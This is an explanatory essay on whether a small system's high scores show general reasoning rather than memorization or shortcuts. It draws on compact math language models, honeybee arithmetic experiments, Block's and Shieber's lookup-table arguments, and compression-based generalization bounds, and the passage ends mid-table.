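# Inferring general reasoning from capability relative to system size

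## The inference from size to reasoning, and its terms

Capability relative to system size is how well a system performs on a stated set of tasks compared with how large it is. Size can mean the number of adjustable values in an artificial neural network, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, or the number of cells in an animal's brain. When a small system performs well, researchers in machine learning and animal cognition often conclude that it has learned a general way of solving problems, because it seems too small to have memorized the answers. The strength of this inference depends on what else could have produced the performance.

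One case comes from language models, which are programs that write text one word-piece (a "token") at a time. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a model with about one billion adjustable values that they trained mostly on mathematical text. It scored 94.01% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for strong secondary-school students. Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 27 times larger, scored 94.10%.

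In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew the inference explicitly from a similar model of their own, which has three billion parameters. They think that mathematics and programming problems mostly require searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, and that these skills compress into a small "reasoning core", while factual knowledge needs a large model. VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3 on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 94.2 and is over 200 times larger. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand more factual knowledge, it scored 70.2, compared with 82.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has popularized the related idea of a "cognitive core", which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes as a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge.

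The other case is the honeybee. In *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019) trained 14 bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze past a card showing one to five shapes. Sugar water was behind the display with one more shape if the shapes on the card were blue, and behind the display with one fewer if they were yellow. After 100 trials, the bees' average accuracy had risen from chance (50%) to about 80%. Howard and colleagues concluded that an insect with fewer than a million neurons can learn and apply the rules "add one" and "subtract one", and that a tiny brain limits cognition less than people had thought.

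### Measures of size

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the stored numbers used in those operations, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. Limite has 1.04 billion parameters.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's parameters. A common estimate is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the corrections. By this formula Prignano and colleagues put Limite at $1.71 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which corresponds to about 270 billion tokens. The figure excludes reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model practises on problems and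 receives a reward for correct final answers. Limite also learned from 5.5 million worked solutions written by VibeThinker-3B, and the figure excludes the compute used to build that teacher model, so a small model's total can omit training that it benefited from.

Compute per answer is the arithmetic a system performs each time it responds. Limite writes an average of 29,863 tokens for each AIME problem. At about two operations per parameter per token, that is about $6 \times 10^{13}$ operations, not counting the extra operations needed to attend to a long text. A model with 31 billion parameters that answered in a thousand tokens would do about the same amount of work. Xu and colleagues raised VibeThinker-3B's score on AIME 2026 from 94.3 to 97.1 without changing its parameters. They had it write 32 solutions to each problem, check the main claims in each, and weight the final answers by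 how well those claims held up.

In animals, the usual units of size are neurons, the cells that receive signals and pass them on, and synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Learning changes the strength of synapses, so a synapse is a closer counterpart to a parameter than a neuron is. For example, *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy network of nine simulated neurons. Seven respond to a visual feature, one combines their signals into a decision, and one signals reward or punishment. Everything the network learns is stored in the strengths of the seven connections between the sensory neurons and the decision neuron.

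Comparing Limite's billion parameters with the bee's neuron count is misleading, because a single neuron in a real brain can have a great many synapses. The neuron count is also approximate. Pfeffer and Wolf (2020), in *Arthropod spatial cognition*, give about 810,000 neurons for a worker bee, while BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* lists about 960,000. A fruit fly has around 100,000 neurons, and a human has roughly 100,000 times as many as a bee. By Pfeffer and Wolf's figures, more than half of the worker's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process what the bee sees.

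### Three explanations of a good score

Memorization is answering from stored information about particular examples, which does not help with new ones. A child who has only memorized the multiplication table can answer 7 × 8 but not 23 × 47.

A shortcut is a rule that works on many new cases of one kind and fails when the conditions it relies on change. Suppose 23 × 47 appears on a multiple-choice test. A pupil can find the answer by multiplying just the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, and picking the option that ends in 1. The trick works for thousands of products the pupil has never seen, as long as only one option ends in the right digit. If the test offers both 1,081 and 1,181, the pupil has to guess.

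General reasoning means using procedures that carry over to new problems of different kinds, including ones unlike those in training. A pupil who splits 23 × 47 into 20 × 47 and 3 × 47 can get 1,081 without being given answer choices. If the pupil also understands why the splitting works, they can use the same idea to multiply in base eight or to find the floor area of a room with an alcove.

Generalization is a broader term that means correct performance on cases that were not in training, whatever method produces it. The pupil who matches last digits and the pupil who splits the products both generalize to new products. Success on new questions is therefore evidence against memorization, but it does not by itself distinguish a shortcut from a general procedure.

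Real systems mix all of these. Schoolchildren memorize the multiplication table and then use it inside long multiplication. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reports that when researchers change the logic of a famous brainteaser to make it much easier, language models often still give the answer to the famous version. The essay also suggests that such errors may affect only questions that resemble a memorized one. So it is useful to ask what produced a system's score on a particular set of tasks, because the answer may differ from one set to the next.

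### Three forms of the inference

People move from size to reasoning in at least three ways, which rest on different premises.

The storage argument is that the system is too small to have stored the answers, so it must be working them out. Its strength depends entirely on how much there was to store. According to *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the AIME sets for 2024 and 2025 contain 30 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999. Storing one answer takes about ten bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$, so an answer key for 30 problems takes about 300 bits. If each of Limite's billion parameters held just one bit, the model would have room for more than three million such keys. It would also need to recognize the questions, but a billion parameters is plainly enough for that.

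Prignano and colleagues filtered their training data to remove overlap with the test questions, which is the evidence against stored answers in Limite's case. Similarly, in the bee experiment, Howard and colleagues never showed a bee the same display twice in training, and they used new shapes in the tests. In both cases, the evidence against stored answers comes almost entirely from the novelty of the questions and very little from the size of the system. The storage argument is strong only when the questions come from a set far too large to list, such as the products of ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, of which there are about $8 \times 10^{19}$.

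The comparison argument is that a system that does more than others of its size must have learned something they have not. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, reported that their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.4 on AIME 2025, against 70.0 for the original DeepSeek R1, which is over 400 times larger. Limite also leads comparable models by a wide margin. One of them, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think, scored 69.38% on AIME 2026.

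Specialization is an obvious candidate to explain gaps like these. On ArXivMath, a set of problems from recent research papers, Limite scored 25.08%, slightly below a general-purpose model with four billion parameters (26.33%) and further below one with nine billion (31.64%). When a user asked it what photosynthesis is, it replied with a passage about one cell dividing into two. Prignano and colleagues present that exchange as a selected illustration, not a measured failure rate. They also gave the model only light training in following instructions, so the exchange is weak evidence about its reasoning. Still, the exchange shows how much a model can stand out on one kind of task without doing so in general.

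The **scale argument** is that larger systems are more general, so size is a reason to expect reasoning. In their 2025 report, Xu and colleagues describe a "mainstream consensus" that small models lack robust reasoning, and they challenge it. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives two reasons why the consensus might still be right. Reasoning may depend on a stock of concrete examples that a small model has no room for. It may also depend on broad abstractions. Goedecke cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which a small model, asked about dogs, showed only a pattern for "dog", while a larger one also had recognizable patterns for "animal" and "pet".

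When two systems of different sizes get the same score, the storage argument implies that the smaller one is more likely to be reasoning, while the scale argument implies that the larger one is. Learning theory has the same conflict. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes mathematical guarantees, based on how far a network can be compressed, that favour networks with fewer parameters, even though larger networks generalize better in practice.

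### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Xu and colleagues reason that if verifiable problems depend on search and error correction more than on memorized facts, then a well-trained small model should rival much larger ones, and they find that it does. A successful prediction of this kind supports the hypothesis only so far as the rival explanations made the result less likely. Probability theory has a standard way to express this, the likelihood ratio:

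$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the system reasons})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the system does not reason})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the score if the system were using a general procedure, and the denominator is the probability of the same score if it were not. Multiplying the prior odds of reasoning (those held before seeing the score) by this ratio gives the posterior odds (those one should hold afterwards).

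In an invented example, an observer thinks before the test that a system is equally likely to reason or not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A system with general reasoning would reach the score with probability 0.8, and one without it would reach the score with probability 0.4. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1, and the probability that the system reasons rises from 50% to 67%. If both probabilities had been 0.8, the score would not have changed the observer's estimate, however high it was.

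"Does not reason" covers both stored answers and shortcuts, but the storage argument applies only to stored answers. Suppose the observer splits the half of the prior given to "does not reason" evenly between the two, and gives each a 0.4 chance of producing the score. The last column of the table shows the result if the system turns out to be too small to have stored the answers.

| Explanation | Before the score | Chance of producing the score | After the score | After the score, with storage impossible |
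|---|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Stored answers | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Ruling out storage raises the probability of a general procedure from 0.67 to 0.80. It also raises the probability of a shortcut from 0.17 to 0.20, because the probability assigned to storage is redistributed proportionally between the two remaining explanations. The general procedure is therefore four times as probable as the shortcut both before and after. If a shortcut were as likely as a general procedure to produce the score, with probability 0.8 for each, the general procedure would reach a probability of only two thirds even with storage ruled out. If the use of new questions had already ruled out stored answers, learning that the system is small would not change the probabilities further.

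Small size does not make shortcuts less likely either, since shortcuts can be very cheap. The nine-neuron network of MaBouDi and colleagues reproduced behaviour that other researchers had taken as a sign of number sense in bees, and it did so by responding to how finely light and dark alternate across a display, with no representation of number at all. (Whether real bees do the same is in dispute, as Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* explains.)

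The scale argument affects the prior odds rather than the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer gives a large system even odds of reasoning and a small one odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that the same score has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the large system and 4 for the small one, because the small one could not have stored the answers. The posterior odds are then 2 to 1 (67%) for the large system and 4 to 3 (57%) for the small one. The small system is still less likely to be reasoning, even though its score is stronger evidence. A less pessimistic prior for the small system could reverse the order, so the storage and scale arguments can both be sound without settling which system is more likely to be reasoning.

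To tell a general procedure from a shortcut, a tester needs questions on which the shortcut fails. For the pupil who matches last digits, these are questions whose answer options all end in the same digit. If a system that reasons would do well on such a test with probability 0.8, and one that relies on the shortcut with probability 0.1, a good result multiplies the odds that the system reasons by 8, whatever its size. Odds of 4 to 1 would become 32 to 1.

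## Counting arguments against lookup tables

An answer key for a 30-question exam fits into about 300 bits, so nearly any system could store one. Storing replies for free conversation would take far more space, because every extra second of talk multiplies the number of things a person might have said. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore used conversation to ask when a system could be answering from a lookup table, which stores an answer for each possible input and computes nothing else.

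### Block's machine

In the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any such test without being intelligent, in the sense of possessing thought or reason.

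Someone typing for an hour could produce only a finite number of strings of sentences, because English has a finite number of words. A team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version is a branching tree, in which the programmers store one reply to each remark the judge might make, then one reply to each remark that might follow, and so on to the end of the hour.

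The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block concludes that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the system produces the behaviour. The process need not be human-like, and Block would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like people but thought by other mechanisms.

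The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the comparison to a toaster. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind by repeating a loop in which it reads a remark, updates its memory and replies. The loop can run only a limited number of times in an hour, so a programmer could replace it with an enormous series of rules of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that". Programmers use a mild version of this rewriting to make software faster. Each step preserves the program's behaviour, and the end result is Block's table. McDermott sees no step at which the intelligence disappears.

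Rewriting the program as a table can still change what it can do, even though there is no sharp boundary between the two. The original program could continue into a second hour, but the table has no entries beyond the first. If general reasoning means having procedures that also work on new problems, the rewriting has removed it.

Block also considered the objection that the table would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

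His main reply was that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a conceivable counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it. He added that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head.

The reply succeeds against a definition, but the inference from size to reasoning is about what explains an actual system's performance, so a machine that cannot exist is not a possible explanation.

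### The compact conception of intelligence

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and looks for the smallest addition to the test that would exclude it. He starts from the crude claim that a system is intelligent if it gives sensible replies on some occasion, which monkeys at typewriters could do by luck. Requiring a general capacity to reply sensibly, whatever the judge says, excludes the monkeys but not Block's machine. Shieber therefore arrives at the "compact conception", on which a system is intelligent if it has this general capacity and does not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

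Exponential here means that each additional bit of conversation doubles the size of the table. There are $2^n$ possible conversations of $n$ bits, so a complete table needs $2^n$ bits even if it stores only one bit for each.

Block had anticipated a condition of this kind and objected that it gives up the purely behavioural approach, since it restricts what happens inside the system. Shieber grants that the restriction is internal but argues that a behavioural test can still reveal whether a system meets it. Block also called such a condition an arbitrary patch. Shieber answers that it makes precise the requirement that the system has not memorized its replies.

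The compact conception faces a harder objection from Block, who suggested a computer that simulates a person's neurons one by one. Such a computer needs no exponential table, but Block argued that it might still not be intelligent. According to Shieber, Block later said this went too far. Anyone who still shares the original intuition will think compactness is not enough for intelligence.

### From a sample to a general capacity

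A judge can ask only a limited number of questions, so Shieber needs a way to infer a capacity from a sample of answers. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner tests a claim by asking random questions of someone who says they know it is true. A lucky guesser might pass one round, but the chance of passing every round by luck shrinks rapidly with more rounds.

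Shieber explains the statistics with a partly red dartboard, where the board stands for all possible questions and the red area for those the system can answer. If 75% of randomly thrown darts land in the red, the red area is probably large. With only four darts, the red area could easily be less than half the board, but with a hundred that is very unlikely.

Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity if it can answer more than a fraction $t_l$ of all questions, and the tester requires it to answer more than a larger fraction $t_s$ of $k$ random ones. The probability that a system without the capacity passes anyway is then less than

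$$e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \frac{(t_s - t_l)^2}{2(1 - t_l)}.$$

If $t_l = 1/2$ and $t_s = 3/4$, then $c = 1/16$ and the bound is $e^{-k/16}$. This is $e^{-6.25}$, or about 1 in 500, for 100 questions and $e^{-18.75}$, or about 1 in 140 million, for 300 questions. Shieber mistakenly gives 1 in $10^{10}$ for 300 questions. The bound is loose, since a system that can answer exactly half of all questions actually has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of getting at least 75 out of 100 right.

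This step matters for storage because replies to 300 particular conversations would take up very little room. But nobody knows in advance which 300 the judge will choose, so a table that is likely to pass has to cover a large share of all possible conversations. The number it has to cover grows exponentially with the length of the conversations.

The calculation assumes that the judge draws questions uniformly and independently from the whole set, which real judges do not do. Shieber points out that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier answers may find failures faster than random sampling. But a judge who keeps to topics the programmers have prepared for learns nothing about the system's general capacity. Someone reading the transcript afterwards cannot tell which kind of judge asked the questions.

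### The physical limit on storage

To show that a system has no exponential table, Shieber calculates the longest conversation that the largest possible table could cover. He returned to the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) and published a worksheet with it.

English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because most letters are partly predictable from those before them. A published upper estimate is 1.75 bits, so taking one bit favours the table by reducing the number of conversations it has to store. At five letters a word and 200 words a minute, speech carries

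$$\frac{5 \times 200}{60} \approx 16.7 \text{ bits per second}.$$

For the storage, Shieber imagines filling the universe with memory at one bit per Planck volume, a cube about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres on each side. Resolving anything smaller would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He treats the universe as a sphere whose diameter is the distance light travels in 13.8 billion years. Its volume is about $1.2 \times 10^{78}$ cubic metres, which gives room for about $2.8 \times 10^{182}$ bits. The longest conversation that a complete table of this size could cover is

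$$t = \frac{\log_2(2.8 \times 10^{182})}{16.7} \approx \frac{606}{16.7} \approx 36 \text{ seconds}.$$

Shieber's own figure is 36.6 seconds, or about 37. The worksheet inverts a conversion factor between metres and Planck lengths, and the correct factor gives 36.4. The error barely changes the answer because the answer depends on the logarithm of the storage. For the same reason, a universe ten times older, with a thousand times the volume, would add only ten bits, or 0.6 seconds, to the length of conversation the table could cover. Covering only half of the possible conversations, as the 50% threshold allows, would add one bit, or 0.06 seconds. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the table would run out after about 800 words, or four minutes.

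A table the size of the universe would also be useless in conversation, since a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. If the memory has to be close enough for signals to arrive during the conversation, the limit falls to about 27 seconds and no longer depends on the age of the universe. For a memory one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, which Shieber considers a more reasonable density, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

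The same formula applies to the models from the previous section. If each of Limite's billion parameters stored one bit, a complete table could cover inputs with about $\log_2 10^9 \approx 30$ bits of variety, or six words of English. Even 100 bits per parameter, far more than anyone should expect from a real network, would lengthen those inputs by little more than a word.

So Limite cannot contain a complete table of replies to prompts as long as an ordinary exam problem. Neither can Qwen3.6-27B, because having 27 times as many parameters lengthens the prompts a table could cover by only $\log_2 27 \approx 4.8$ bits, or about one word. Since the argument rules out complete tables for small and large models alike, it gives no reason to credit the smaller one with more reasoning.

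### Adding twenty numbers

It is hard to say exactly what a sensible reply is, or what a system must do to produce one. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque avoids this problem by replacing conversation with addition. He challenges the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. In Levesque's version, the person cannot add, and each message is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers.

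Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to pick a chapter, the second to pick a section, and eventually reaches an entry that gives the sum. The book needs $10^{200}$ entries. Levesque estimates that the universe contains about $10^{100}$ atoms, so each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ entries. A partial table does not help much, since one with $10^{20}$ entries has a $10^{-180}$ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

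Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they never realize that the symbols stand for numbers.

A person can rely on a huge amount of memorized material and still be adding, so the amount is not what separates the two books. Levesque imagines a Book C that comes with a device storing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, about $10^{20}$ entries, which he put at the limit of what engineers could build. The person looks up one pair at a time and keeps a running total. This is still addition, with ten billion "digits" instead of ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could read the answer off the device without knowing how to add.

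Levesque looks at whether the method extends. Book B would need perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, while Book A is useless for a list of twenty-one numbers. This is a better guide to general reasoning than the size of the table, but checking it requires knowing how the system works or testing the system on longer lists.

Levesque concludes that once a complete table is impossible, the only way to get the sums right is to take the numbers apart and combine the pieces, which is in effect adding. This is convincing for exact sums. Changing any one of the 200 digits changes the answer, so a method that ignores part of the input will fail. He then argues that unrestricted conversation in Chinese is more complex than addition and must be at least as hard to fake. This is less convincing, because a reply can be acceptable without depending on every word of the remark it answers.

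### Partial tables, templates and shortcuts

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA shows how well a small program can do when judged by loose standards. Block describes a version about 200 lines long that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. A sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" ELIZA also swaps "you" and "I", so it can turn "You don't agree with me" into a question about why the speaker thinks so. A single rule like this covers any number of sentences and takes up almost no storage. ELIZA rarely fools a probing questioner for long, so it would fail a demanding test.

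Block replied to the objection about size by pointing out that real people get bored, misread things and ramble. He argued that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small tree of stored replies with tricks like ELIZA's.

McDermott insists that the table must be exhaustive, without added programming tricks. One of his examples is a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A template with a slot for the name needs only one branch, but the program then stores and retrieves information about the conversation, so it is no longer a pure lookup table. McDermott argues that if tricks can include any programming technique, one could describe any program that passes the test as a table with tricks added.

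McDermott also doubts that simple tricks would shrink the table enough to matter. He allows the judge up to 85 words a turn from a vocabulary of 10,000, with some leeway for names and punctuation, and counts about $10^{367}$ possible remarks. Over 50 exchanges, that makes $10^{18,350}$ branches (he gives $10^{17,500}$). Most of these remarks are nonsense, but a complete table must include replies to them too.

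McDermott's rule is fair to apply to Block's example, which depends on the machine being obviously trivial. It does not help in judging real systems, which need not be exhaustive. Showing that a complete table cannot exist does not rule out a system that stores some answers, fills in templates for others and gets the rest wrong.

Whether a partial table can score well depends on how varied the questions are. Levesque's random lists are the worst case for it, since no list is more likely than another. But if the same 500 questions make up 80% of what customers ask a shop's help desk, a system that stores answers to those 500 would probably score above 75% on a random sample of customers' questions. Shieber's bound would correctly imply that the system can handle more than half of what customers ask, but it could not answer any question outside those 500.

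The counting argument does not rule out shortcuts, even when the questions are random and there are too many to store. Suppose a tester turns Levesque's sums into a multiple-choice test in which every option ends in a different digit. The pupil can then pick the right option for all $10^{200}$ lists by adding only the last digits, which requires nothing larger than Book B's table of 100 sums. Random sampling would never expose this shortcut, because it gives the right answer to every question in the test.

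Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the Turing Test. He leaves open whether some other argument shows that passing the test is not enough for intelligence. His compact conception assumes that a system with a general capacity and no exponential storage is intelligent. The physical limits and the sampling bound can show that a system meets those two conditions, but they do not test the assumption.

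## What learning theory proves about compact models

No real system, large or small, can store an answer for every possible input, so counting possible inputs gives no reason to favour small systems. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when success on training examples carries over to new ones, relates a model's size to the number of examples it fits. If the examples far outnumber the bits needed to write the model down, the model cannot have done well by storing each answer separately.

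Blumer and colleagues proved an early theorem of this kind in *Occam's razor* (1987), named after the maxim to prefer the simplest explanation. They showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also an efficient method of learning. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* points out that they assumed error-free examples drawn independently from one source. Later versions allow for errors.

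### The compression bound

Suppose someone draws $m$ examples independently from some source. A model's training error is the fraction of these examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it errs on a new example from the same source.

The proof starts with a single model that someone chose before seeing any examples. As with Shieber's dartboard, the model's error on a large random sample is probably close to its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error on $m$ random examples by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$.

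But training picks a model from a huge number of candidates after seeing the examples, and the chosen model may fit them by luck. If a thousand pupils guess their way through a ten-question true-or-false test, one of them will probably get everything right. To allow for this, the proof adds up the chances of a misleading result over all the candidates. It gives each model a share of the total permitted failure probability, $\delta$, and a model whose description takes $L$ bits gets $\delta \times 2^{-L}$. As long as no model's description is the beginning of another's, these shares add up to at most $\delta$, however many models there are.

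What remains is to choose $\epsilon$ for each model so that its failure probability equals its share. Solving $e^{-2m\epsilon^2} = \delta \times 2^{-L}$ for $\epsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This holds for all models at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. A more general form replaces $2^{-L}$ with any prior probability $P$ assigned to the model, and $L \ln 2$ with $\ln(1/P)$. Both forms require choosing the code or prior before seeing the examples. Otherwise, one could give a one-bit description to whichever model happened to fit them best.

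For a model with a description of one million bits and $\delta = 0.05$, $L \ln 2$ is about 693,147 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so the description length accounts for nearly all of the bound on the gap. With 100 million examples, the gap is at most $\sqrt{693{,}150 / 200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.059$, or about 6 percentage points. With one million examples, it is at most about 59 points, which theorists call a vacuous bound because guessing on yes-or-no questions gives an error of only 50%. If the model makes no training errors, the same steps give a tighter bound, $(L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/m$, which is about 0.7 points for 100 million examples.

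The guarantee therefore depends on the length of the model's description relative to the amount of data. A model of any size gets the 6-point guarantee if there are 100 independent examples for each bit of its description.

This makes the storage argument exact. Suppose coin tosses decided the answers to 100 million yes-or-no questions. No model can beat 50% on fresh questions of this kind, so with 95% probability no million-bit model gets more than about 56% of the original answers right. A million-bit model that gets 98% right on as many real questions must therefore have picked up regularities in the answers, though these may be the kind a shortcut exploits.

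### Why parameter count is a poor stand-in

A network's parameter count gives only an upper limit on its description length. Networks usually store each parameter in 16 or 32 bits during training. At 16 bits each, Limite's 1.04 billion parameters take up about 17 billion bits, and a 6-point guarantee at that length would need about 1.7 trillion independent examples. But Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that a network with billions of parameters must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples, because anyone could recreate it from the training program, the random starting point and those examples.

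In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using correct labels in some runs and random labels in others. A network with 1,649,402 parameters fitted all 50,000 training images perfectly in both cases. On new images, it scored 86% after training on correct labels and 10%, the level of chance, after training on random ones. A network with a simpler design and slightly more parameters (1,735,178) scored only 52% after training on correct labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted about a million random labels with 95% accuracy.

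The random labels for CIFAR10 contain $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits of information. A description of a network that reproduces them must be about that long, even given the images. A network that fits the correct labels may have a much shorter description. Both networks have the same number of parameters, so no guarantee based on parameter count alone can explain why only one of them generalizes.

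Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that much of classical learning theory measures how flexible a whole class of models is, such as all the functions a network can compute with some setting of its parameters. If that class can fit random labels, the theory's generalization guarantee is vacuous for every network in it.

A network can fit its training data with functions that generalize or with functions that do not, so something must make training favour the ones that generalize. A popular answer is that networks favour simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and looked at which functions of yes-or-no inputs it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up disproportionately often. But the paper expresses doubt that this bias approximates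 any universal standard of simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reports that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice in training, strongly favours functions that a short program can compute.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a function simple does not explain why it predicts well. The classical theorems depend on the simplicity of a class of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues see no comparable theorem linking a property of an individual network, such as small weights, to low error on new data. The compression bound does provide such a link if the code is fixed in advance, because only a few models can have short descriptions. But it applies only after training has produced a compressible model, and it does not explain why training did so.

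A low parameter count can also be misleading. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a network can memorize $N$ labelled points with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, as long as no two points are too close together. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is a thousand parameters for a million points.

The network is a lookup table stored in the digits of its weights. It first maps each point to a position on a line. The construction divides these positions into about $\sqrt{N}$ groups and gives each group two very long whole numbers, one made by joining the positions of all its points and the other by joining their labels. Given an input, the network finds its group and extracts positions from the first number one at a time until one matches the input's position. It then outputs the corresponding label from the second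 number.

The packing reduces the number of parameters but not the total number of bits. Each long number needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, so $\sqrt{N}$ of them need about $N$ bits. Vardi and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. A network with $W$ parameters of $B$ bits each has only about $2^{WB}$ possible settings, so a network with far fewer than $N$ parameters needs many more bits per parameter. Kajitsuka and Sato proved a similar square-root result for transformers, the design behind most language models, in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024).

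Vardi and colleagues left open whether ordinary training could find such a solution. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarizes measurements in which transformers trained in the usual way store only about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. The constructions are therefore unlikely to describe real networks, but they show that a small parameter count rules out memorization only if the precision of each parameter is also limited.

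### Guarantees for language models

To get a useful guarantee for a language model, researchers have to compress it without ruining its predictions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such guarantee. It counted each document as one example, because documents can be independent draws, unlike successive words in a document. This left relatively few examples, so the researchers had to compress the model drastically.

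The researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design with 124 million parameters, from random starting values that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. They let training change the parameters only along a limited set of random directions, so a much shorter list of numbers recorded everything the model had learned. They then rounded those numbers and compressed the list.

Their bound covers the model's loss on new documents. The loss on a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is low when the model predicts well. The proof requires the loss to have an upper limit, but it has none because $p$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. To keep $p$ away from zero, they mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions.

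Guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The compressed model was guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits, and its measured loss on held-out text was 10.53. An ordinary GPT-2 did far better, at 4.35 bits, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous because it was higher than the loss from guessing. The theorem therefore gave a meaningful guarantee only for a model that often wrote ungrammatical text and was much worse than the one people used.

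Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as examples. Tokens depend on one another, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality still works if one compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. With billions or trillions of examples, they no longer needed to compress models during training and could instead quantize finished ones, rounding each parameter to fit into a few bits. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, they used versions with two bits per parameter.

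| Model | Source | What counts as an example | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Lotfi and colleagues (2023) | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
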